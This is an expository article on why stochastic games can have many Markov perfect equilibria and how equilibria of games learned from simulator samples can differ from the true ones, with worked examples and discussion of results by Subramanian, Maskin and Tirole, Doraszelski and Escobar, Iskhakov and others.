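# Multiple equilibria in learned stochastic games and the difficulty of planning separately

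## Stochastic games, Markov perfect equilibrium and learned models

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models several decision-makers who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions help to change. Economists use these games to study firms that compete over many years, and computer scientists use them to study software agents that learn at the same time. The players often do not know the exact rules, but they can estimate them from data, compute an equilibrium of the estimated game (a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own) and act on it.

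When a game has several equilibria, players who plan separately can fail even if each computes a sound plan, because their plans may belong to different equilibria. For example, if two players can succeed by either of two routes as long as they both take the same one, one may plan to take the left route and the other the right.

### The game and its payoffs

*Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021) uses the standard finite version of a stochastic game, which has finite sets of players and states and a finite set of actions for each player. A state s describes the current situation. In every period, all players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously, and their choices form the joint action a. The state and joint action determine each player's immediate reward, rᵢ(s, a) for player i, and the probability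 P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. Given s and a, earlier events have no influence on the next state. The game also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t periods from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward today.

In the two-route game, a small example, two players each choose L or R once. Their choices together determine the probability q of reaching a state that gives each player a payoff of 1 in every later period. Otherwise, they reach a state where the payoff is always 0. The game has three states including the start, which is the only one where the players' choices matter.

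A Markov strategy πᵢ for player i assigns to each state a probability distribution over that player's actions. It may randomise, but it may not depend on how play reached the state. Write π for a full profile, one strategy per player, and π₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. Player i's normalised payoff from starting state s is

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = (1−γ) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the player's reward in period t and E denotes the average over all the randomness in play. The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the payoff is a weighted average of one-period rewards and stays on their scale. In the two-route game the first period pays nothing and every later period pays 1 with probability q, which gives each player γq, or 0.9q when γ is 0.9.

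Much of the computer science literature leaves out the factor (1−γ). *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) is one example. With γ = 0.9, leaving it out makes payoffs, and any errors measured in payoffs, ten times as large for the same game.

Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). His games had two players with exactly opposed interests and, instead of discounting, a positive chance of ending at every step. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, any such game has a value, and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the state. The chance of ending acts like discounting because, if a game stops with probability 1−γ after each period, the probability that it is still running t periods later is γᵗ, which is the discount weight.

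### Markov perfect equilibrium

A profile π is a Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE) if, for every player i, every starting state s and every alternative Markov strategy π′ᵢ,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

The inequality must hold from every state, including states that play would never reach if everyone followed the profile. This requirement is why the equilibrium is called "perfect", and it rules out plans that rely on a threat the player would not want to carry out if the time came.

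Exact equilibrium is often too much to ask of a computation, and certainly of a computation based on estimates. A profile is an α-approximate MPE if

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − α

for the same players, states and alternatives. Call the most that a player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs the player's deviation gain. Then an α-approximate MPE is a profile in which no deviation gain exceeds α. Suppose that q in the two-route game is 0.8 when the choices match and 0 when they differ, and that both players mean to pick L but slip, independently, one time in twenty. Their choices match with probability 0.905, so each gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.905, about 0.652. A player who stopped slipping would match with probability 0.95 and get 0.684. The deviation gain is about 0.032, and the slipping pair is a 0.033-approximate MPE. The definition limits only what one player could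 gain alone. It does not require the strategies to lie near those of any exact equilibrium, and it says nothing about what the players could achieve by changing together.

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that a discounted game with finitely many states and actions, any number of players and any relation between their interests has an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state. Fink's motivating case was a group of firms competing for a market, where each period's decisions affect the situation the firms face in the next. The name "Markov perfect equilibrium" came later from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who were already using it in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (1987). In the companion paper *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (1988), they studied two firms that move in turn, each committed to its latest choice for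 two periods. A firm's strategy in that model depends only on its rival's current choice.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the first betrayal and then punishes forever, are not Markov strategies unless the state records the history they depend on. In a repeated game with a single state, a Markov strategy must use the same action probabilities in every period. Excluding history-dependent punishments matters because they greatly enlarge the set of outcomes that an equilibrium can support, as Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) point out in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*.

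Including the last joint action in the state would seem to allow tit-for-tat again. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, rule this out by deriving the states from the payoffs. Roughly, two histories belong to the same state if they leave each player with the same preferences over what to do next, provided the other players also treat the two histories alike. Many models, including the one Subramanian and colleagues use, take the states as given, so what MPE excludes depends partly on how the modeller defined them.

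In their 2001 paper, Maskin and Tirole defend the Markov restriction as the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, and as a way of letting bygones be bygones. They add that it often reduces the number of equilibria and leaves fewer parameters to estimate from data, both of which matter for learned games. Bhaskar and colleagues find the strategic reasons for the restriction limited, but show that only Markov equilibria survive if one player moves at a time, memory is bounded and payoffs contain small private shocks. Their argument does not extend to simultaneous moves, where two players can each react to an irrelevant past event just because the other does.

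Maskin and Tirole quote a different worry, raised by the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a bargainer's strategy is always to demand half of the surplus, but the bargainer has demanded 60% seventeen times in a row. Under the Markov restriction, the opponent still expects a demand of half next time. Maskin and Tirole reply that the example describes players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that a version of Markov perfect equilibrium in which players update their beliefs fits it better. The worry still has some force for players who have planned separately, since a Markov strategy includes no provision for noticing that the other side is following a different plan.

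### The one-player problem behind a best response

Fix the strategies of everyone except player i. The others then become part of the environment, and player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a changing environment. Subramanian and colleagues write this process out. Its transition probabilities are averages over what the others might do:

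P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the others' possible actions a₋ᵢ. Its reward r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) is the same kind of average of rᵢ. In the two-route game, if player 2 picks L with probability 0.95, player 1 has a choice between L, which leads to the paying state with probability 0.76, and R, which leads there with probability 0.04. Player 2 has disappeared from the problem except as a source of those two numbers.

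One-player problems of this kind are well understood. Let w(s) be the best payoff obtainable from state s. It satisfies

w(s) = max over aᵢ of [ (1−γ) · r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ · Σ P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) · w(s′) ],

with the sum over next states s′. To solve the equation, start from any guess for w, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess and repeat. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, gives the classical proof that this works: each round shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses by a factor of γ or better, so all guesses converge on a single solution. With γ = 0.9, twenty-two rounds cut the initial error to less than a tenth. The player may have several optimal strategies, but they all yield the same payoff.

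Neyman also proves a result, due to the statistician David Blackwell, that a single strategy using neither randomness nor memory is optimal from every state. No strategy does better, even one that depends on the whole history of play. The definition of MPE therefore needs to compare πᵢ only with Markov alternatives. If the others play Markov strategies, a player gains nothing from being able to use tit-for-tat or a more elaborate strategy. Maskin and Tirole prove the corresponding statement for their duopoly.

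In an MPE, therefore, each player's strategy πᵢ is an optimal solution to the decision process that the other players' strategies create. In an α-approximate MPE, each πᵢ comes within α of the optimum of its process. A game is harder than a collection of separate decision problems because each player's process depends on the other players' strategies.

Fink's existence proof uses the same construction. Each profile gives each player a one-player problem, and the strategies that attain its optimal value are that player's best responses. The proof maps every profile to its set of best responses. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a general result about maps from points to sets, then guarantees that at least one profile belongs to its own set of best responses, and such a profile is an equilibrium.

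### From samples to a learned game

Suppose the players know the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of the true game, the one they will actually play, but not its transition probabilities. Subramanian and colleagues assume access to a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any given state and joint action. This assumption is generous because it lets a player learn what follows a rare state or an unusual joint action without steering the real system into that state or persuading the other players to try those actions.

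The procedure is to call the simulator n times for each state and joint action and use the observed frequencies as probabilities:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of calls at (s, a) that returned s′) / n.

The learned game is the original game with P replaced by P̂. Suppose the simulator is called 100 times at the start of the two-route game with both players choosing L, and 83 of the calls return the paying state. The learned q for that pair of actions is then 0.83, and the learned payoff is 0.747, while the true payoff might be 0.72. The total number of calls is n times the number of states times the number of joint actions. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of players, and ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state. Learned games also arise without a simulator, as when economists routinely estimate the parameters of dynamic games from records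 of how firms behaved.

Subramanian and colleagues give two reasons to estimate the whole game rather than only how good each action is in each state, which is often enough for a single learner. First, when several players learn at once, each faces a changing environment, which undermines the guarantees of one-player methods. Second, action values may not contain enough information. They cite a two-state game by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues whose only MPE requires players to randomise. At that equilibrium both of a player's actions are equally good, so the values alone do not determine the probability of playing each one.

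A solver then takes the learned game and returns one equilibrium, exact or approximate. Subramanian and colleagues call the solver a planning oracle and do not specify how it works, though in their numerical example they solved a non-linear program. Finding an equilibrium is hard in general. With two actions and twenty states, a single player has more than a million deterministic Markov strategies. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate MPE is PPAD-complete. The class PPAD includes the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, and they consider a polynomial-time algorithm for the class unlikely. A solver may therefore return only an approximate equilibrium, which adds its own error to the error from sampling.

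### One planner or several

In one of two possible arrangements, a single planner collects the samples, builds one learned game, runs the solver once and gives each player its strategy, so the players' strategies all come from the same profile. Subramanian and colleagues assume this arrangement throughout.

In the other setting, every player queries the generative model independently, builds its own learned game, runs its own solver and plays its own part of the solution. Subramanian and colleagues call this the more interesting setting but leave it aside as "challenging due to the multiplicity of MPE". Each solver returns a full strategy profile, so player 1's solution includes a strategy for player 2, and player 1's own strategy is a best response to it. If player 2's solver has returned a different equilibrium, player 1 faces a different Markov decision process from the one it solved.

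## Why a stochastic game can have several equilibria

Two solvers can return different equilibria only if the game has more than one. The number of equilibria, and whether the differences between them matter, depend largely on how the players' interests align or conflict.

### One player, or two with opposed interests

Suppose a single person made both choices in the two-route game, with q = 0.8 when the choices match and 0 when they differ. Choosing L for both and choosing R for both would be optimal, each worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A one-player problem can have several optimal solutions, but they all have the same payoff, because repeated updating leads to a single best payoff from each state.

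Shapley extended the updating argument to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, known as zero-sum games. Start with any guess w(s) for the payoff player 1 can secure from each state. The guess turns the choice of actions in state s into an ordinary table of payoffs, whose entry for the joint action a is

(1−γ) · r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · w(s′),

where r is player 1's reward and the sum runs over next states s′. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such table has a value, an average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. Shapley's operator replaces w(s) with this value in every state at once.

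Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. The entries of the two tables then differ by at most γd, because the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. A strategy that guarantees player 1 at least v in one table guarantees at least v − γd in the other, so the values of the two tables also differ by at most γd. The operator is therefore a contraction, which means it shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its size. The operator leaves a solution unchanged, so it would also leave the gap between two different solutions unchanged. Since it must shrink that gap, there can be only one solution.

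Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable, as Subramanian and colleagues point out. If (π₁, π₂) and (μ₁, μ₂) are equilibria, then so are (π₁, μ₂) and (μ₁, π₂). Let V be player 1's payoff and v the value of the game. Player 2 cannot lower V by leaving the first equilibrium, so V(π₁, μ₂) ≥ v. Player 1 cannot raise V by leaving the second, so V(π₁, μ₂) ≤ v. Therefore V(π₁, μ₂) = v. Neither player can gain by deviating from this pair, because π₁ guarantees player 1 at least v and μ₂ holds player 1 to at most v.

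The two-route game becomes zero-sum if player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. Player 1 then wants the choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Both must randomise evenly, and the value is 0.36. Suppose each player also has a third option, a button that picks L or R with equal probability. Pressing the button and tossing a coin are different equilibrium strategies, but every pairing of them is worth 0.36. Players who plan such a game separately, with the same correct model, can therefore choose different equilibria without changing either player's expected payoff.

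### Shared interests

In the original two-route game both players want the same thing, and yet it has equilibria that do not mix. Let y be the probability that player 2 picks L. Player 1 gets 0.72y from L and 0.72(1 − y) from R. L is therefore the best response when y is above one half, R is the best response when y is below one half, and at exactly one half the two are equally good. Player 2 faces the same comparison, so the game has three equilibria:

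- Both players pick L, and each gets 0.72.
- Both players pick R, and each gets 0.72.
- Both players randomise evenly, their choices match half the time, and each gets 0.36.

The players have nothing to decide in the other two states, so these are all the MPEs. Their values differ, and their strategies are not interchangeable. If one player plays L from the first equilibrium and the other plays R from the second, both get 0. Even randomisation is also an MPE, because L and R both yield 0.36 against an opponent who tosses a coin, so neither player can improve on it alone. A solver may therefore return it, even though it looks like a poor plan.

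The contraction argument fails because a table with separate payoffs for each player can have more than one value. At the start of the two-route game, the next states are worth 1 and 0. Even with those correct numbers, the update can produce 0.72 or 0.36, depending on which equilibrium of the table it uses. Two identical guesses can end up 0.36 apart, which is impossible under a contraction. Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan note in *Robustness of Markov perfect equilibrium to model approximations in general-sum dynamic games* that learning methods built on this kind of update need very strong assumptions to converge. One such assumption is that every table that arises during learning has an equilibrium that gives each player its maximum payoff. The two-route game meets that condition and still has three equilibria.

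In a general-sum game, where players' interests may be opposed, shared or anything in between, Fink's theorem guarantees only that at least one equilibrium exists. Deng and colleagues give another proof, using a continuous map that shifts probability towards any action that would do better than the player's current strategy. The MPEs are exactly the strategy profiles that this map leaves unchanged.

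When both players in the two-route game pick L with the same probability x, the map leaves x unchanged only at 0, 1/2 and 1. At x = 0.6, L yields 0.432 while the current strategy yields about 0.374, so the map raises x to about 0.62. At x = 0.4, it lowers x to about 0.38. Brouwer's theorem, which Deng and colleagues use, guarantees that a continuous map of this kind has at least one fixed point, but doesn't determine how many.

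Players may also disagree about which equilibrium is best. *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2009) describes two firms in a market that can support only one. Each period, both firms decide whether to stay or to leave for good and collect a scrap value. Suppose a monopolist earns 1 per period, two competing firms earn nothing, the scrap value is 5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

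In one equilibrium, firm 1 leaves immediately and firm 2 stays, which gives them normalised payoffs of 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. In another, the roles are reversed. In the third, each firm leaves with probability one ninth in every period while both remain, and each gets 0.5. Each firm prefers the equilibrium in which the other leaves, so common knowledge of all three equilibria would not determine which one they play.

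### Several states and expectations about the future

The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of such choices in a game. Suppose chance first sends the players to one of ten junctions, each with its own copy of the L-or-R choice. An MPE must specify behaviour at every junction, and behaviour at one doesn't affect incentives at another. Any combination of the three local equilibria across junctions is therefore an equilibrium of the whole game, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equilibria for ten junctions and almost 3.5 billion for twenty.

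If the ten junctions are equally likely, the payoff from the start depends only on the number of junctions at which the players randomise evenly. The 59,049 equilibria therefore have only eleven distinct payoffs, ranging from 0.324 to 0.648.

When one decision leads to another, the equilibrium played in the second affects the best choice in the first. Suppose player 1 can either end the game now, with a payoff of 0.5 for each player, or continue to a single two-route choice in the next period. Continuing is worth 0.648 if the players will take the same route and 0.324 if they will randomise evenly. Player 1 should therefore continue in the first case and stop in the second, although the rules and immediate rewards are the same in both.

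Expectations can create several equilibria even if the players never move at the same time. Suppose two players take turns, and on each turn a player either does the other a favour or ends the game. A favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1, raises the other player's by 3 and passes the turn. Ending the game leaves both with 0 from then on. With γ = 0.9, a player who expects favours to continue forever expects a normalised payoff of about 0.89 from doing one, and so should do it. A player who expects the other to end the game next turn expects −0.1 from a favour, and so should end the game now. Each expectation comes true if both players hold it, so the game has at least two equilibria.

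In a third equilibrium, each player does the favour with probability 1/2.7, about 0.37, which makes the two actions equally good for the other player. Once the payoffs from the next state are fixed, each state of this favour game is a one-player choice. The game has several equilibria only because it loops, so the best action today depends on what the players will do tomorrow, which depends in turn on the day after. If the game had a known last turn, the player on that turn would end it, the player before would foresee this and stop too, and the only equilibrium would be to stop immediately.

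The definition of the state can have a similar effect. Doraszelski and Escobar consider a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the other player gets −g. With only one state, the only MPE is for both players to defect in every period. They then let the state be "on" until someone defects and "off" forever after, without changing any rewards.

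If g = 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the game now has three equilibria. The players can cooperate while the state is on, for a normalised payoff of 1. They can also always defect, for a payoff of 0, or cooperate with probability 0.61 while the state is on, for a payoff of about 0.09. A modeller who adds a record of past behaviour to the state may therefore also add equilibria.

### How many equilibria to expect

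Almost all finite stochastic games have finitely many MPEs. Haller and Lagunoff proved this in 2000, and Doraszelski and Escobar later gave a shorter proof. "Almost all" means that for any fixed players, states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factors, the lists of rewards for which the result fails have zero total volume in the space of all possible lists.

Doraszelski and Escobar write the equilibrium conditions as a system of equations. In each state, a player's probabilities must add up to 1, and every action the player uses must do as well as a chosen reference action. They call an equilibrium regular if the matrix of derivatives of these equations with respect to the probabilities has full rank. Roughly, any small change in the strategies then violates at least one equation at first order.

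A regular equilibrium has no other equilibrium arbitrarily close to it. The set of all equilibria is closed and bounded, so if every equilibrium is regular, there are only finitely many. Herings and Peeters strengthened this result in 2004 by showing that the number is almost always odd, as it is in the two-route game, the exit game and the favour game.

Exceptions are easy to construct because realistic models often give their rewards a special structure. If the state of the repeated prisoners' dilemma is the last pair of actions, the game can have a continuum of equilibria. Its rewards do not depend on the state, which places it in the set of zero volume. The theorem also concerns changes in the rewards, with the transition probabilities held fixed. In the learned games that Subramanian and colleagues study, the rewards are known and the transition probabilities come from data, so the theorem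 does not guarantee a finite number of equilibria for any particular reward function.

The number of equilibria can be finite but very large. *Recursive Lexicographical Search* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) computes every MPE of a model of two firms that sell an identical product. The firm with the lower production cost serves the whole market at a price equal to its rival's cost, and so earns the difference. In each period, either firm can pay to replace its plant with one that uses the best available technology. The production cost of that technology falls randomly over time. The state consists of the two firms' costs and the cost of the best technology.

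These costs can never rise, so the game never returns to a state it has left. Iskhakov and colleagues therefore solve the final state first and work backwards. In each state they find all the local equilibria, given a choice of equilibrium for the states that can follow, and then go through every combination of choices. They prove that each state has one, three or five local equilibria.

Several arise only in states where both firms are behind the best technology. If both firms invest, their costs become equal and neither earns anything from the new plant until one of them moves ahead again. A common pattern is therefore two equilibria in which exactly one firm invests and a third in which both randomise. The totals grow very quickly with the number of possible cost levels:

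| Cost levels | States | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 127 |
| 4 | 30 | 46,707 |
| 5 | 55 | 192,736,405 |

With three cost levels, only five of the 14 states can have more than one local equilibrium. The economic outcomes range from both firms randomising over investment and expecting zero profit to a single firm obtaining a monopolist's payoff. Nearly all the equilibria are asymmetric, although the two firms start out identical. Economists commonly look only for symmetric equilibria, so they would miss most of these.

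Making the firms take turns to invest reduces the number of equilibria, but usually not to one. Iskhakov and colleagues found a unique MPE when the firms alternate and the technology is certain to improve in every period. When turns are assigned at random, they found about three million equilibria with six cost levels.

They conjecture that when a finite game has several MPEs, it is generally because different equilibria can be combined at different stages. This explains the size of their totals well, but not why a game can have more than one equilibrium at all. The two states of the favour game form a loop, so they belong to a single stage under their definition, yet the game has three equilibria.

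### Why action values are not enough

The action value Qᵢ(s, a) is player i's payoff if the players take the joint action a in state s and follow a given profile from then on. If that profile is an equilibrium, the action values may not be enough to recover it.

The favour game shows how this can happen. In its randomised equilibrium, the player whose turn it is gets 0 from either action. The other player gets a normalised payoff of 0.3 from a favour and 0 if the game ends. Now suppose that doing a favour reduces the player's immediate reward by 2 instead of 1. To keep the players indifferent, the probability of a favour must rise from 0.37 to 0.74, but every action value remains the same. The two games therefore have the same table of action values but different equilibrium strategies. A learner that has only the table cannot tell which probability is right, because that depends on the rewards.

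A learner could avoid this difficulty in the favour game by settling on one of the two equilibria without randomisation. That is impossible in the two-state example by Zinkevich and colleagues, because its only MPE requires randomisation. As Subramanian and colleagues describe it, only player 1 has a choice in the first state and only player 2 has one in the second, as in the favour game.

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, concluded that existing variants of value iteration, which repeatedly update action values and derive strategies from them, fail to find stationary equilibria in some general-sum games. They proved that in a class of these games, value iteration instead finds cyclic equilibria, in which strategies change from one period to the next. This failure can occur even when a game has only one MPE, so it is separate from the problem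 of choosing among several.

### The difficulty of finding them all

Deng and colleagues showed that even one approximate MPE is hard to compute in the worst case. Listing every equilibrium is harder, because the game with k junctions has 3ᵏ of them, so the number of steps needed to write them down grows exponentially with the size of the game. Iskhakov and colleagues developed a method that takes time proportional to the number of equilibria. It took 0.008 seconds to find the 127 equilibria with three cost levels and 45 minutes to find the 193 million with five. The method requires a game that moves in one direction through its stages and a way to find every equilibrium within each stage.

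Finding an equilibrium with a specified property can also be much harder than finding any equilibrium at all. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium without randomisation is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

Their proof turns the search for an approximate MPE into a problem about a huge network of separate paths and loops. One end of one path is known, and the task is to find any other end. This problem is PPAD-complete, but finding the other end of that same path is PSPACE-complete. This shows how much harder a problem can become when it requires one specific solution, though it does not prove that selecting a particular MPE is equally hard.

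Economists often use less exhaustive methods. One is to start from a guess and update it repeatedly, hoping it will settle. Iskhakov and colleagues quote Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, who used this method in a 2010 study of competing platforms and found that the guesses often oscillated, especially when there were several equilibria.

Another approach, the homotopy method, starts from a version of the game with an equilibrium that is easy to find and follows that equilibrium while gradually changing a parameter. *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite, 2010) helped to develop the method for finding multiple equilibria. Iskhakov and colleagues plotted all the equilibria of their alternating-move game while they reduced the size of random shocks to investment costs. The game had a single equilibrium when the shocks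 were large. As the shocks became smaller, the path of that equilibrium split repeatedly, and other paths appeared that were not connected to it, so a method that follows only the original path would never reach the equilibria on them.

Most applied work therefore relies on whichever equilibrium the computation produces. Ulrich Doraszelski and Ariel Pakes, whom Iskhakov and colleagues quote, wrote in 2007 that "any algorithm which computes an equilibrium implicitly selects an equilibrium". The selection may depend on the starting guess, the order of the updates or the path the algorithm follows, none of which is part of the game.

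## How estimation error adds, removes and shifts equilibria

A solver works on the learned game, whose equilibria usually differ from those of the true game. In the two-route game, matching choices reach the paying state with probability 0.8 and differing choices never do. If the samples instead give 0.83 when both players choose L and 0.77 when both choose R, both matching pairs are still equilibria, but the randomised equilibrium moves. To keep the other player indifferent, each player must now pick L with probability 0.77/1.60, about 0.481, rather than 0.5.

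Estimation error can also create an equilibrium. Let q be 0.8 for (L,L), 0.28 for (R,R) and 0.3 when the choices differ. L is the better choice whatever the other player does, so (L,L) is the only equilibrium. But with 100 simulator calls for each pair of choices, the estimate for (R,R) is at least as high as the estimates for both mismatched pairs about one time in four. In those cases (R,R) is an equilibrium of the learned game, although in the true game it is worth 0.252 to each player and (L,L) is worth 0.72. With 10,000 calls for each pair, this happens less than one time in a thousand.

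Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, warn that small changes to payoffs "can add or remove equilibria". More data removes false equilibria like the one above but does not always restore true ones that have gone missing.

### Limits of learned equilibria

Suppose the estimated transition probabilities P̂ₙ converge to the true ones, P, as the number of calls n grows. For each n, let πⁿ be an MPE of the learned game, and suppose these profiles converge to a profile π. Then π is an MPE of the true game.

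The proof relies on the continuity of payoffs. For any profile π, let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and let rᵢ,π be the list of player i's average rewards in each state. Player i's payoffs from all starting states are then

Vᵢ = (1−γ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ rᵢ,π,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1, so the payoffs vary continuously with both the strategies and the transition probabilities.

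The limit π must be an equilibrium of the true game. Otherwise, some player could gain c > 0 from some state by switching strategies. By continuity, the same switch would gain more than c/2 against πⁿ in the learned game for large enough n, which is impossible because πⁿ is an equilibrium of that game. The argument also holds for a solver that returns αₙ-approximate equilibria, provided αₙ shrinks to zero.

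Mathematicians call this property upper hemicontinuity, and game theory lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove it in the same way for games played once. The estimates converge to the true values by the law of large numbers, so the property implies that with enough samples every learned equilibrium lies close to a true one. If learned equilibria instead kept turning up at least some fixed distance from every true equilibrium, a subsequence of them would converge, because the set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded. The limit would be a true equilibrium at least that distance from every true equilibrium, including itself, which is impossible.

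The result depends on the states staying the same as the estimates change. In their 2001 paper, Maskin and Tirole give an example in which it fails because they derive the states from the payoffs. Player 1 goes up or down, and player 2 sees the choice and answers left or right. In every game in a sequence, player 2 slightly prefers left after up and right after down, so player 1 goes up. In the limit, player 2 is indifferent between left and right. Under their definition, "up" and "down" then belong to the same state, so player 2 must answer both the same way, and player 1's best choice is down. If the modeller fixed two separate states in advance, player 2 could keep answering differently, and the limiting profile would still be an equilibrium.

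Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024) explain in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* that when a game has a continuum of states, such as all possible prices, rather than a finite set, payoffs may not vary continuously with strategies in any useful sense, and some games have no equilibrium in stationary strategies. They divide the states and actions into finitely many cells and solve the resulting finite game. If the state and action spaces are bounded and closed, the costs are continuous, and the probability of every set of next states varies continuously with the current state and actions, a fine enough division gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game, even though that game may have no exact equilibrium.

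### Equilibria that come and go

The converse property, lower hemicontinuity, requires every true equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria of the learned games. A small change to the two-route game shows that this can fail. Let q be 0.8 for (L,L) and 0.10 for the other three pairs. If player 2 picks R, player 1 reaches the paying state with probability 0.10 on either route, and the same holds with the players swapped. Neither can gain by switching, so (R,R) is an equilibrium, worth 0.09 to each player. The only other equilibrium is (L,L), worth 0.72 to each.

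The samples will usually break the tie. (R,R) is an equilibrium of the learned game only if its estimate is at least as high as the estimates for (L,R) and (R,L). The three estimates have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The probability that (R,R) remains an equilibrium is about 0.38 with 100 calls per pair, where exact ties between estimates are fairly common, and about 0.34 with 10,000. It approaches one third as n grows. If the players keep adding samples to the same data set, (R,R) will stop being an equilibrium of the learned game and become one again infinitely often.

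When (R,R) survives, the learned game usually has an extra equilibrium as well. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for (L,L), 0.12 for (R,R), 0.09 for (L,R) and 0.10 for (R,L). The learned game then has a third equilibrium, in which player 1 picks L with probability 0.027 and player 2 picks L with probability 0.041. Apart from exact ties, the learned game therefore has either one equilibrium or three, while the true game has two. As the estimates improve, the extra equilibrium moves towards (R,R), as upper hemicontinuity requires.

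Losing (R,R) does not harm players who prefer (L,L), but the better equilibrium can also depend on a tie. Suppose the state in the repeated prisoners' dilemma is "on" until someone defects, but stays on with probability only 8/9 even after mutual cooperation. Once it goes off, it stays off and both players defect, earning 0. While it is on, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per period, and a lone defector gets 5. With γ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 8/9) = 0.5, and a single defection is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. These values are equal, so cooperating while the state is on is only barely an equilibrium.

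If 90 of 100 simulator calls return "on" after mutual cooperation, cooperation is an equilibrium of the learned game, and so is cooperating with probability 0.994. If only 88 do, the only equilibrium is to defect in every period. Each case occurs about half the time, however large n is. Even a perfect solver would not find an equilibrium worth 0.5 to each player in the second learned game.

Single decision-makers also face ties, and the MIT notes trace the failure for games to the same failure for best responses. If two actions are equally good, one will usually look better in the samples. A single decision-maker loses nothing by choosing it, since both actions have the same true value. In a game, that choice changes what the other player should do, and the players can end up at an equilibrium with a very different payoff.

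The missing profiles remain approximate equilibria of the learned game because the deviation gain of a fixed profile varies continuously with the payoffs, as Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) show in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*. At (R,R) the gain rises from zero to slightly above zero, which is enough to exclude the profile from the exact equilibria. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) also uses approximate equilibria. It approximates a game by games with fewer strategies and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria of the full game to be limits of approximate equilibria of the smaller ones.

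### Equilibria that persist

Most equilibria do not depend on a tie of this kind. An equilibrium is regular if the equilibrium equations have an invertible matrix of derivatives there. Doraszelski and Escobar proved that every regular equilibrium persists under small changes in the rewards, discount factors and transition probabilities, so their result applies to small errors in a learned game.

In the two-route game, let x and y be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 pick L. Player 1's equation is

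x · [U₁(L) − U₁(R)] = 0,

where U₁(L) and U₁(R) are the payoffs from the two routes, given y. It holds if player 1 never picks L or if the two routes are equally good. In the original game, with q = 0.8 for either match, the left-hand side is 0.72x(2y − 1). At the even randomisation, its derivative is 0.72 with respect to y and 0 with respect to x. Player 2's equation has the same derivatives with x and y exchanged. The matrix is therefore invertible, and the equilibrium is regular.

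By the implicit function theorem, every nearby game then has exactly one solution near the old one, and that solution moves smoothly as the game changes. The derivatives also determine how far it moves. With the estimates of 0.83 and 0.77, L is better than R by 0.027 at the old equilibrium, which leaves player 1's equation off by 0.0135. Dividing by 0.72 gives the shift of about 0.019 in player 2's probability, from 0.5 to 0.481.

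A solution to the equations might not be an equilibrium. When q is 0.8 for (L,L), 0.28 for (R,R) and 0.3 for mismatched choices, (R,R) solves both equations, although either player would gain by switching to L. This happens because an action that a player never uses contributes zero to the equations, however high its payoff. Doraszelski and Escobar therefore also show that at a regular equilibrium every unused action is strictly worse than the actions in use. After a small enough change in the game, the unused actions are still strictly worse and the actions in use still have positive probability, so the nearby solution is an equilibrium.

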